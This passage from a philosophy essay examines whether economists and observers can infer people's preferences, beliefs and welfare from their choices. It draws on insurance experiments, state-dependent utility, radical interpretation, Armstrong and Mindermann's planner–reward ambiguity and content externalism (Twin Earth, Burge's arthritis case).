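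In a note to the same introduction, however, they say that if economists have applied the method rigorously, nobody could know anything else relevant about the choice, apart from possible side effects on the wider economy. This is hard to reconcile with their modesty elsewhere. We could know whether the woman sees her pessimism as a bias or a considered attitude, and whether she wanted the cover so that she wouldn't have to worry. Both seem relevant, and Ross's own account of preference allows for them, since what people say about themselves is also behaviour to interpret, though the lottery task doesn't record it.

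### The values in the method

In a later paper on these questions, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev (2026) argue that economists can't infer welfare from inconsistent choices without relying on values of their own, and should say what those values are. The value they most want to keep is normative individualism, which ties what is good for a person to that person's choices. Under this principle, an option can be better for her only if she would choose it in some context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context.

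Many choices fall between these two conditions, because people choose one way in some contexts and another way in others. Economists then have to give up one of two values, consumer sovereignty or context-independence, which they can hold together only when a person's choices don't vary with context. Consumer sovereignty means accepting each choice as right for the context in which the person made it, which leaves no room for mistakes. Context-independence means assuming that what is good for a person stays the same when only irrelevant features of the setting change, which implies that some of the person's choices were wrong.

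Lecouteux and Mitrouchev classify the quantitative intentional stance as a method that gives up consumer sovereignty and keeps the other two values. They credit it because it makes explicit what counts as an error, which they think most rival methods do not. In their view, its main restriction is that it applies only to people whose preferences are orderly enough to fit one of the models.

The method may not always respect normative individualism, though, because a model with three or four parameters can't reproduce everything about a person. Suppose someone would buy the $2.40 policy in any context, even if the form called it a lottery, but the formula that best fits her other choices implies that she should refuse. The economist would then call refusing better for her, although she wouldn't refuse in any context. Harrison and Ross could reply that this would be evidence against the model,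 and that a careful economist would revise it. They would need to test people on choices close to the ones they mean to judge, not just rely on a good overall fit.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy. They would accept a person's choice as her own best judgement only if she knew about the irrelevant things influencing it. An economist who found that the word "insurance" made someone more willing to pay would tell her so and let her decide again. This idea is attractive, and it would sometimes resolve the question about the pessimistic buyer. But knowing about an influence isn't always enough to escape it, as they acknowledge in the case of people who lack self-control.

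Kolmar (2026) goes further, arguing in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* that economists cannot infer welfare from choices without making assumptions about what people should value, though they often say they make none. In his view, they need such assumptions to decide, among other things, how to divide up the options, which rule connects preferences to choices, and how satisfying a preference relates to what a person experiences. People may also face options they have never experienced, so that even they don't know what they are choosing. He concludes that theories meant to define welfare by people's own attitudes rely in practice on claims about what is good for people whatever their attitudes.

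The insurance example supports the first part of this argument. Someone has to choose the rule that connects preferences to choices and decide whether "$20 and insured" is a different outcome from "$20 and lucky". Changing the rule turned a loss of 45 cents into a gain of 42. But an economist who chooses a rule because it best fits a person's lottery choices is not obviously making a claim about what is good for her. The economist makes such a claim when deciding that a pattern that fits her choices deserves respect or, like Bleichrodt and colleagues, that it needs correcting. Ross can accept that economists make these decisions, since he doesn't offer his account of welfare as a theory of what makes a life go well. He would find it harder to accept Kolmar's description of these decisions as hidden, because Harrison and Ross ask economists to state their assumptions before looking at the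 choices they will judge.

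## Whether choices settle which preferences a person has

In the insurance experiments, the economists told people the odds. Outside the laboratory, people usually aren't told the odds, so an observer has to infer both their beliefs and their preferences from the same choices.

Suppose a woman doesn't mind which of two tickets she gets. One pays her $30 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays her $30 if it stays dry. Her indifference has at least two possible explanations. The more natural one is that she thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and would value the money equally in either case. The other is that she thinks rain is only 25 per cent likely but would value the money three times as much if it rains, perhaps because she would need a taxi home. She would still be indifferent, because a 25 per cent chance of something worth 3 to her is as good as a 75 per cent chance of something worth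 1.

### Why more bets don't help

It would be no use offering her other bets on the weather. Take any ticket that pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it stays dry, and let U be the utility she gets from money on a dry day. If she thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and values money equally in both cases, the ticket is worth

0.5 × U(x) + 0.5 × U(y)

If she thinks rain is 25 per cent likely and values money three times as much when it rains, the ticket is worth

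0.25 × 3U(x) + 0.75 × U(y) = 0.75 × U(x) + 0.75 × U(y)

The second figure is always one and a half times the first, so both attributions rank every pair of tickets in the same order.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a general method for constructing different attributions that fit the same choices. If one attribution gives an event probability p, another can give it any other probability q above zero, provided the utility of everything the person might receive in that event is multiplied by p/q. The product of probability and utility stays the same, and so do all her choices. Her bets therefore constrain her beliefs and utilities jointly but don't determine either separately.

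In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices obey certain rules of consistency, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability for each event. The probability is unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. Many people concluded from Savage's result that bets reveal beliefs, but Baccelli stresses that no choice a person makes can confirm this assumption.

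The resulting error can be large. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives an example in which a person thinks an event is 10 per cent likely, and her winnings would be worth 81 times as much to her if it happens as if it doesn't. An observer who ignored this difference in value would conclude from her bets that she thought the event 90 per cent likely.

Watching her respond to news does not help either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely to be issued before rain as before dry weather. If she first gave rain a 50 per cent chance, her odds on rain rise from 1:1 to 2:1. If she first gave it a 25 per cent chance, they rise from 1:3 to 2:3, but money still matters three times as much to her in the rain, so she again bets as if the odds were 2:1. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) makes the general point that new information changes a person's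 beliefs but not her utilities.

### Quine and Davidson

The American philosopher W. V. Quine had found a similar problem in translation. He imagined a linguist who meets people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but later he says "Gavagai" when he sees a hare. Perhaps the word means "rabbit" and he has mistaken the hare for one, or perhaps it covers both animals. Whether he accepts a sentence depends on what he takes it to mean and on what he believes, so the linguist can defend a doubtful translation by changing the beliefs she attributes to him.

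Quine limited such adjustments with the principle of charity, by which the linguist should assume that the speaker believes roughly what she would believe in his place. Even so, Quine thought that rival translations could fit everything the speaker was disposed to say. He concluded that no translation was uniquely correct, which is a stronger claim than saying we lack the evidence to find the correct one.

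His student Donald Davidson took up the problem under the name of radical interpretation. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter can't establish what a sentence means without knowing what the speaker believes, or what he believes without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson proposed that the interpreter hold the speaker's beliefs fixed by assuming that he is mostly right about his surroundings. She can then work out what his sentences mean from the occasions on which he accepts them.

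From 1978 Davidson added preferences to his account, so the interpreter had to discover beliefs, meanings and preferences together. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, traces this project to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had shown in the 1920s how to derive both degrees of belief and strengths of preference from choices between gambles. Ramsey's method required an event that the person didn't care about in itself, such as a coin toss. Baccelli objects that the method has to assume this indifference, because choices alone can't establish it.

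Davidson had a different objection to gambles. An interpreter who offers someone "$30 if it rains" must already know how to say so in that person's language. He proposed starting instead with which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true. The interpreter would first identify the speaker's words for "not", "and" and "or", and then work towards the rest. Rabinowicz thinks the project still faces serious difficulties. Even if it overcame them, it would not produce a single answer. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, rival interpretations of a speaker always remain, with no objective criterion for choosing between them.

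### Two patterns in the same person

Dennett accepted a version of this view. He thought that if two ways of interpreting a person fitted about equally well, and better than any others we could devise, there would be no further fact about which was correct.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many exceptions. Brown has found some order in the exceptions, so he uses a more complicated rule and makes fewer errors. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that Brown has to work harder, while he himself is getting just as rich by placing more bets. Dennett sees no need to call either of them wrong.

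Jones and Brown disagree about some items in the series, but the two accounts of the woman with the tickets predict the same choice for every bet she could make on the weather. Nobody could therefore profit by using one account rather than the other to predict those bets. If both also fitted the rest of her conduct equally well, Dennett would say that nothing made one true and the other false.

Dennett doubted that a person's behaviour often fits two radically different interpretations. In a note to *True Believers*, he borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. A short message in cipher may have two unrelated solutions that both make sense, but this becomes less likely as the message gets longer. People do and say so much that Dennett considered the possibility of radically different interpretations "practically negligible".

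### Planners and rewards

Dennett assumes that people are more or less rational, much as the code-breaker assumes that the message makes sense. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without Dennett's assumption. The question arose from attempts to build machines that learn what people want by watching what they do.

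Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she values it. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all her skill, habits and biases. Together, the two parts produce her policy, which is what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her further would add nothing. They then ask which pairs of planner and reward function could have produced that policy.

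Any reward could have, given a suitable planner. The table applies their main cases to the homeowner who paid extra for a low deductible.

| Attribution | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Money and security | Sensibly on the whole, with some mistakes about small chances |
| Fully rational | Doing exactly what she does | She always takes the action she values most |
| Anti-rational | Not doing what she does | She always takes the action she values least |
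| No reward | Nothing | She follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation |
| Intended, reversed | Losing money and being insecure | She mostly defeats her own purposes, with some lapses |

All five attributions predict that she will buy the low deductible, and they agree about everything else she would ever do.

The formula that economists fit to lottery choices already allows the reversed attribution. The chance that someone picks option A depends on D/μ, where D is how much more A is worth to her than the alternative and μ is how erratic her choices are. Reversing the sign of all her utilities reverses the sign of D, so if we also make μ negative, D/μ and every prediction stay the same. Economists sensibly require μ to be positive, but they don't infer this from the choices.

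When several theories fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an attribution's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The fully rational, anti-rational and no-reward attributions are about as short as possible, because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines. Reversing the intended attribution adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

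The intended attribution is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Calling this irrational is much easier than working out what each person would have paid without the bias, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

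Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the short and reversed attributions for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the intended attribution is longer. They also considered counting the program's running time as well as its length, and requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated, but neither helps much. For example, one could satisfy the second rule by treating the homeowner as following a fixed list in half of all situations and as fully rational in the rest.

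Dennett has a good answer to some of this. Saying that the homeowner values doing exactly what she does is like saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. An observer who had seen only some of her choices could not use such a desire to predict the others. The same goes for the fixed list. But the reversed attribution predicts new choices exactly as well as the intended one and is just as compact a pattern. To exclude it, Dennett has to appeal to his rule that people want what they ought to want, such as comfort and freedom from pain. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one about what is reasonable to want or do that no observation of behaviour could establish.

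### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong draws a stronger conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He holds that when we say someone has certain preferences, we are always adopting an interpretation for some purpose, never simply stating a fact about the world. Dennett's purpose was to predict people. Armstrong's is to find out what would satisfy them, and an attribution that helps with prediction may not help with that.

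In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, he compares rival attributions with two physical theories that make the same predictions about every possible observation, so that a physicist can use either. But the choice between attributions matters to someone who wants to do a person good. A friend who means to give our ticket-holder $30 should wait for a wet day if money is worth three times as much to her then, and otherwise has no reason to wait. A friend who believed the reversed account of the homeowner would try to ruin her.

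Armstrong thinks we rarely notice that we are interpreting other people because we do it by instinct, with the same mental equipment we use to understand ourselves. Our attributions come easily and usually predict behaviour well, so they seem like plain facts. People once used the same equipment on the weather and concluded that Thor was angry. An angry god is a simple explanation to anyone with human empathy, but without that empathy it is far more complicated than electromagnetism.

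A reader called Veedrac objected that they really do prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be mistaken. Veedrac compared preferences with temperature. We can choose a scale that gives hotter things higher or lower numbers, but some things are hotter than others whichever scale we choose. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, and that it is enough that we have them according to our own way of interpreting each other.

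Veedrac seems right about the reversed attribution. If "valuing" something just means tending to bring it about, a person who constantly works against security doesn't value it, and the reversed account is a perverse way of stating the intended one. But the comparison with temperature doesn't settle which of the homeowner's actions are mistakes. One observer may say that she values security highly and chooses well, and another that she values it moderately and exaggerates small risks. They disagree about whether she should have bought the policy, not about which scale to use. Economists who choose differently between the two models of risk have the same disagreement.

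### What other evidence can do

More behaviour does narrow the range of attributions, as Dennett expected, if the observer also assumes that the person's wants are fairly stable and that she pursues them with some success. We could not tell from our ticket-holder's bets on the weather alone whether money is worth three times as much to her on a wet day, but if she never takes taxis and happily walks home in the rain, it is hard to see why it would be.

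Choices under uncertainty are sometimes enough to reveal a person's beliefs. Several economists, including Jacques Drèze, had concluded that choices could reveal her beliefs about an event only if she could influence it, as a runner can when she bets on her own race. Baccelli argues that choices can also reveal her beliefs about events she can't influence, provided that she departs from expected utility in the right way.

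Suppose she is a pessimist, who gives rain a weight of 0.4 when it would bring her the larger prize and 0.6 when it would bring her the smaller one. Dry weather then gets a weight of 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. In the original example, we got from 50 per cent to 25 per cent by halving the weight on rain and multiplying the weight on dry weather by one and a half. The same changes here would make her weights add up to 1.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, when they should add up to 1 in both. No other adjustment works either, so only one combination of weights and utilities fits her bets.

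The argument assumes that how much she values money in the rain doesn't depend on which ticket she holds. Even if that is true, the argument gives us only the weights she puts on rain, which combine her beliefs with her pessimism. She may think rain is 50 per cent likely, but we would need a further reason to say so.

Most people find one another less puzzling than this suggests. We usually agree about who is hungry, who is in love and who has acted foolishly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but argue that we can agree only because we share normative assumptions before we start observing. They also cite two studies that show limits to the agreement. In one, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In the other, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for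 one of the answers.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose the more principled assumption that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Someone who acts out of habit may be avoiding the effort of planning, and someone who worries about a rare disaster may be relying on the examples that come to mind most easily. An observer can then expect certain kinds of mistake and give more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. They say this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and openly count the assumption's normative appeal in its favour.

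Their proposal seems better than a preference for simplicity alone, because it leads to testable predictions, for instance that people with more time will make fewer mistakes of a given kind. But the tests can't show that a considered choice is closer to what someone really wants than a hasty one, since a man who agonises for a month and then takes the safe job may just have lost his nerve.

We could ask the ticket-holder how likely she thinks rain is, but to rely on her answer we have to assume that she understands the question, knows her own mind and wants to tell us the truth. Most of us would accept her answer if she said 25 per cent. The economist Robert Nau thought that only such reports could reveal a person's true probabilities, although he called them unsubstantiated. Speaking is a kind of action, so Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knew everything the homeowner would ever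 do, also knew everything she would ever say. The observer still couldn't rule out that she always said the opposite of what she wanted.

Speech can also make a preference more definite than it was. Dennett imagines a diner who asks for some baked beans, and a waiter who asks how many. We often have to state a more specific preference than we have, and stating it gives us a reason to want exactly that. A woman who has never thought about rain in percentages may say "25" because someone asked her for a number, and then bet accordingly.

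When different preferences could explain the same act, evidence about how the person reached the decision can distinguish between them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he has both remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, have concluded from his manner that he will win, and hope to flatter him by losing.

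If we knew that Alice had estimated her chances from the cards and would have folded if her chances had been poor, we would say she wanted the money. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, we learn this by reading the program she follows, in which one quantity is labelled "P_win". They point out that the inference works only if the label means what it seems to mean, and that human brains don't come with labels. A racing pulse is also ambiguous, since it may indicate fear or excitement. We would have to interpret it in light of what else Alice did, so it adds to the evidence from behaviour but doesn't replace it.

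### Whether mentalists escape

Mentalists such as Hausman hold that a person has beliefs and preferences whether or not we can infer them from her choices. On this view, the ticket-holder thinks rain has a particular probability, such as 50 or 25 per cent, even if all her bets are compatible with other probabilities.

The philosopher Edward Elliott sets out the disagreement in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Constructivists hold that probabilities and utilities are only a way to describe a person's preferences between options, so two descriptions that yield the same preferences are equivalent. Realists hold that degrees of belief are psychological quantities that help to cause those preferences. Elliott is a realist, but he accepts that some descriptions differ only in notation. Multiplying all of a person's probabilities by ten, for example, is like measuring a table in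 millimetres instead of centimetres. But on his account, if we change her degree of belief in something from 50 to 25 per cent and adjust her utilities so that her preferences stay the same, the new description is of a different mind.

Realists have a reason to look for further evidence when a person's bets don't settle what she believes and prefers. Elliott thinks the normal role of degrees of belief involves evidence as well as behaviour. If the ticket-holder has just read a reliable forecast that gave a 25 per cent chance of rain, she probably believes it. Dennett's rule that people believe the relevant truths their experience has made available leads to the same conclusion. Both approaches assume that she takes forecasts seriously, so realists still have to assume some rationality.

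If all the evidence of every kind still fitted both attributions, a mentalist could insist that one of them was true. That isn't absurd, since many facts about the past will never be recovered. But we know what sort of event would have made a lost fact about the past true, and the mentalist must likewise explain what in the woman makes it true that she believes 25 per cent. If two attributions fit everything about the role that a belief or preference plays, functionalists such as Dietrich and List can no more point to a further fact that makes one of them true than Dennett can. Fodor can, provided that the brain contains the structures he takes beliefs to be.

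Even a complete account of the homeowner's brain might not settle which of her choices were mistakes. Suppose neuroscientists found the mechanism that makes her give extra weight to small chances of loss. They could explain why she bought the policy with the low deductible and predict when she would do so again. They would still have to decide whether the mechanism was part of her preferences or interfered with her acting on them.

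## Whether the content of a preference depends on the world outside the person

Externalists about content hold that a complete account of a person's brain might not settle what she wants, because two people could be exactly alike inside and still want different things. Harrison and Ross agree, and take this as a reason to deny that preferences are in people's heads at all. The best-known examples supporting externalism were about the meanings of words and the contents of beliefs, but they can be adapted to preferences.

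### Wanting water

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it isn't H<sub>2</sub>O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. English speakers there call it "water".

Putnam's story takes place in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, has an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and the same words running through his head. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the double couldn't be exact, but other examples avoid this problem.) Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless referred to H<sub>2</sub>O and his double's to XYZ. When we call something water, we mean it is the same liquid as the stuff we usually call water, and whether it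 is the same liquid depends on its chemistry, even if nobody knows that chemistry yet.

Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". He applied the argument only to meanings at first but, according to a New Statesman article, later extended it to thoughts.

Externalism also applies to desires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a desire is satisfied only if the world comes to be the way the person desires it to be. Suppose Oscar and his double each prefer water to beer with their dinner. If Putnam is right, Oscar prefers H<sub>2</sub>O to beer and his double prefers XYZ to beer. If someone secretly swapped their jugs, neither man would get the drink he preferred, though both would still enjoy their dinner.

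Putnam's example of gold is a more convincing case of a preference that depends on the outside world than his example of water. A thirsty man may want whatever quenches his thirst, in which case Oscar and his double want the same thing. But most of us can't tell gold from a good imitation and rely on jewellers to do it for us, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour. If a bride prefers a gold ring to a brass one and her jeweller sells her a fake, she hasn't got what she preferred, even if she never finds out, so her preference depends on a difference she can't detect.

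### Wanting treatment for arthritis

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that what people believe and want also depends on how others around them use words. He imagined a man who knows a good deal about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it there. The man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his leg.

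Burge then imagines that the same man had lived in a different society. His body, his sensations and all the words he has heard and spoken are the same, up to the moment when he tells the doctor about his thigh. But in this society doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that this man has no beliefs about arthritis. Neither he nor his neighbours use the word as we do, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up our idea of arthritis. When he says that he has arthritis in his thigh, he expresses a different belief, which is true.

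Suppose the man's doctor has time to treat only one complaint, and the man would rather have the arthritis in his thigh treated than his cough. No doctor in our society can give him what he ranks first, because there is no such condition, but his doctor in the other society can prescribe a treatment. The two preferences differ, although the situations differ only in how other people use the word "arthritis".

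Davidson was not convinced by Burge's argument. He had once thought that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. If he and a better-informed friend had both said that Carl had arthritis, he thought, simply telling a distant doctor that they agreed could have misled the doctor. One would have to add that Davidson had an odd idea of arthritis, which he took to show that his belief differed from his friend's. McKinsey also questions whether Burge's argument shows that the contents of beliefs depend on the believer's society.

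Davidson's objection seems stronger for preferences than for beliefs. Suppose our homeowner asks for a $500 deductible without considering that she might make two claims in a year. Some kinds of insurance apply the deductible to each claim and others apply it once a year. If her insurer applies it to each claim, she has agreed to pay up to $1,000 in a year with two fires. But Davidson pointed out that we often hold people to the public meaning of their words without supposing they had it in mind. The contract binds her to those terms, but it doesn't follow that she preferred them.

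### A vending machine in Panama

In 1987 Dennett made a similar point with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state, which Dennett called Q, and the customer can have a drink. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight also puts the machine into state Q, but this time in error.

Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where it also accepts the quarter-balboa, a local coin of the same size and metal. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake. But if a Panamanian company has chosen the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the machine is now doing its job when it accepts one and making a mistake when it accepts an American quarter, although nobody has altered its mechanism.

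If we are willing to say that the machine prefers some coins to others, we should say that it preferred American quarters in the United States and prefers quarter-balboas in Panama. This matters for Ross's account, which relies on distinguishing people's preferences from their mistakes, because the machine responds to a given coin in the same way in both countries, but the response is a mistake in only one.

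Dennett thought there was no fact about what Q means beyond facts about why people built or chose the machine and what they use it for. He thought the same was true of people, except that natural selection designed us. Other philosophers, including John Searle, have objected that a machine's states have only the meaning that its users give them, whereas our thoughts have a meaning of their own.

### Three separate claims

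Philosophers have used examples like these to support three claims. The first is that the content of a preference depends on the person's surroundings. The second is that a preference has no inner realisation, meaning that no distinct, recurring state of the nervous system is that preference or carries it. The third is that what a person prefers depends partly on someone interpreting them.

Twin Earth supports only the claim that the content of a preference depends on the person's surroundings. If Putnam is right, Oscar and his double wanted different liquids in 1750, when no interpreter on either planet could have told the liquids apart. The story also allows Oscar's preference to be realised by a distinct state in his brain. His double could have the same kind of state, which could be a preference for H<sub>2</sub>O in Oscar and for XYZ in his double.

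Putnam later left more room for interpretation. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), he says he would use the word "water" to translate a Twin Earth man's remark about a glass of water. Whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating, since a chemist ordering supplies would need the footnote but a waiter wouldn't.

Surfaces with different physical properties can look the same colour, and the same surface can look different in different conditions. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that the beliefs we attribute to each other in everyday life are similarly distinct from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. If the same is true of preferences, two people could share a preference without sharing any particular inner state. What someone prefers may also depend partly on who is interpreting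 them, just as the colour of a thing may depend partly on who is looking at it.

| Example | Does content depend on surroundings? | Is there no distinct inner state? | Do the facts depend partly on interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Earth | Yes, on chemistry | Leaves this open | Leaves this open |
| The arthritis patient | Yes, on how other people use words | Leaves this open | Only in that other people help to fix what his words mean |
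| The vending machine | Yes, on where and why people use it | No, it has state Q in both countries | To some extent, since its users' purposes determine what counts as a mistake |
| The comparison with colours | Not directly | Supports this, at least for everyday attributions | Supports this, if colours depend on observers |

### From outside content to no inner state

Harrison and Ross discuss Carol, who goes to work because she believes that she will get paid and prefers the pay to a day off. They think this can be true even if no distinct, recurring state of her nervous system realises the belief and no other realises the preference. They call beliefs and preferences virtual states of the whole person, and insist that virtual states are real. In a note, they say that such states generally have no distinct neural realisations because their contents vary partly with conditions outside the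 body. They describe this as a widespread though not unanimous view among philosophers, and cite Burge in support.

The conclusion doesn't follow from that reason. The vending machine goes into the same distinct state whenever it accepts a coin, and engineers could find that state by examining the machine. But what the state indicates still depends on where people have put the machine.

Davidson made the same point about sunburn in 1987. Leclerc (2005) reports in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography* that Davidson thought meanings could be in the head even though outside things help to identify them, just as his sunburn was a condition of his skin even though it required the sun. A man burnt by a lamp might have skin just like Davidson's and not be sunburnt. Borgoni and Souza (2009) explain in *Davidson's Externalisms* that, for Davidson, outside things help to determine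 what a mental state is because they caused it. Similarly, a state of the patient's brain might count as a preference for arthritis treatment because of how he and his neighbours learned the word "arthritis". *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also concludes that meanings are in the head, although external reality partly determines which meanings they are.

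Leclerc objects that sunburn is a poor comparison. Burnt skin isn't about the sun, whereas a belief about the sun is, and being about something is a relation to it. The two do differ in this way, but that doesn't seem to make the inference valid. State Q is inside the machine even though it is about coins, at least in the sense in which Dennett thinks our own states are about things.

Harrison and Ross could reply that they deny only that preferences match recurring kinds of brain state. Davidson also denied this. He held that each particular belief is some physical event, but thought externalism could help to refute the view that each kind of belief is a kind of brain event. If Oscar and his double are in the same kind of brain state but want different liquids, being in that state can't be enough to make someone want water. However, everyone in that state who grew up on Earth might still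 want water, and the restriction to people who grew up on Earth would make little difference to neuroscientists, since it excludes no one they study.

It is harder to say whether the same preference could have had a different content. The skin that the sun burnt could have been burnt by a lamp instead. But if the patient had wanted treatment for some other disease, we would normally say that he had a different preference. Burge notes that people ordinarily take differences in content to be differences in mental states. If the brain state could have had a different content and the preference could not, then the preference can't simply be the brain state.

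Drai (2003), in *Externalism and identity*, argues that Burge's examples don't by themselves refute the view that each mental state is identical with a physical state, but that a similar example about change does. The vending machine suggests how such an example might work, since the content of its state changes when it is moved but its mechanism doesn't. Someone could answer that a man who becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby in another city is still the same man with the same body. So the argument succeeds only if a preference's content is essential to it, unlike a man's being an uncle. Even then, a brain state could carry the preference without being identical to it, as paper carries the words of a contract.

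Lalor's *It Is What You Think* (1997) gives Harrison and Ross better support. In Lalor's example, Thrifty Theo wants to buy briquets for his grill. He couldn't recognise a briquet and doesn't know that briquets are made of coal dust, but he finds a dealer in the telephone directory and relies on the dealer's knowledge. Lalor argues that the power of Theo's want to get him briquets depends not only on his brain and skills but also on structures outside his head: the directory, the dealer and other people's use of the word "briquet".

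The philosopher Colin McGinn held the opposite view, that people with identical brains have mental states with the same causal powers because those states produce the same movements. Lalor thinks this treats behaviour as mere movement. Theo's movements would vary widely with the dealer's address and opening hours, but in each case he would be trying to get briquets. Lalor's point seems right, and it resembles Dennett's point about the many ways of ordering shares. But a key has the power to open a door only because it fits the lock, and it is still a distinct object in your pocket. Lalor shows that we need to mention the world around Theo to explain how he gets his briquets, but not that Theo's brain has no distinct state that carries the want.

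### Preferences more exact than their owners

Harrison and Ross also argue, without relying on the Twin Earth or arthritis thought experiments, that the more exactly an economist specifies the content of a preference, the less plausible it is that the preference is literally in someone's head.

The pessimistic woman paid $2.40 to insure against a 10 per cent chance of losing $15. We could say that she would rather be safe than sorry, and she would probably agree. If we said she would pay $2.80 for the cover but not $2.85, she might not be sure. An economist would add that she weights her chance of keeping the money by a curve that turns 90 per cent into 85.4 per cent. That may be the best short description of her choices, but she wouldn't recognise the curve as hers if we showed it to her.

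Harrison and Ross argue that most people who choose investment funds don't work out the best fund in their heads and then make a mistake that someone could point out to them. The economists' methods identify what Harrison and Ross call "virtual intentions", which most investors couldn't identify or use to judge their own decisions.

Dennett noticed that ordinary language can have a similar effect. A diner may ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Without his words, others would have little reason to attribute such a specific desire to him. But like the diner who had to say how many baked beans he wanted, he may not have wanted anything so exact, and might have been just as happy with three eggs.

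This example doesn't quite support Harrison and Ross's conclusion. If the diner didn't care how many eggs he got, then "he wants exactly two" was an inaccurate description of his preference, not an accurate description of a preference located somewhere else. Likewise, the economist's curve may be more exact than the woman's preferences, because she made a limited number of choices and the formula fills in the rest.

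The curve, if accurate, could be in her head even though she doesn't recognise it. A nervous system can embody a parameter without representing it. Your pupils narrow as the light gets brighter, and an optician could plot exactly how much. You couldn't pick out your own curve from a set of ten, and your brain needn't contain a description of it, but the curve records how your eyes and nerves work. The woman's pessimism might similarly depend on how strongly some part of her brain responds to the prospect of a loss.

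On the other hand, it might not depend on any one part. Dennett once heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful and accurate, but no line of the program contained that instruction. The tendency resulted from many other instructions working together. If the woman's pessimism is like this, Harrison and Ross are right that it has no distinct inner state. But the reason has nothing to do with the world outside her, since everything that produced the chess program's tendency was in the program. We can't tell which comparison is correct from how exact the description is, because we could describe the pupils and the queen as exactly as we liked.

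### What the doubles share

Oscar and his double both go to the pump when they are thirsty. A psychologist explaining this may not care that one comes back with H<sub>2</sub>O and the other with XYZ. Fodor argued in 1980 that psychologists should study only what such doubles have in common. Philosophers call this shared content "narrow" and content that depends on the surroundings "wide".

Lalor describes a comparison that makes narrow content attractive. A shopkeeper accepts a $20 note because of how it looks, and would accept a good forgery just as readily, so where the note was printed makes no difference to the sale. Preferences, too, may affect what we do only through their inner features, and not through what they are about. The philosopher Colin Allen answered that forgeries work only because most notes are genuine. If that is right, facts about where notes come from help explain why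 shopkeepers accept any of them.

The narrow content of a preference is hard to state, because "water" already refers to the liquid on Earth. One proposal is that narrow content is a rule that determines the wide content of a person's preference from their surroundings. The rule gives H<sub>2</sub>O for Oscar's surroundings and XYZ for his double's.

In 1982 Dennett proposed describing what doubles share as a notional world, which is roughly the environment that would best suit a person as they are now. We would infer that environment from the person, much as someone might work out from an unfamiliar kitchen gadget what sort of fruit it is for. Oscar and his double have the same notional world, which contains a clear liquid that is good to drink. Burge's patient has the same notional world in both societies, and in it a single disease can affect both joints and thighs. This explains why he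 goes to the doctor and says the same thing in both societies.

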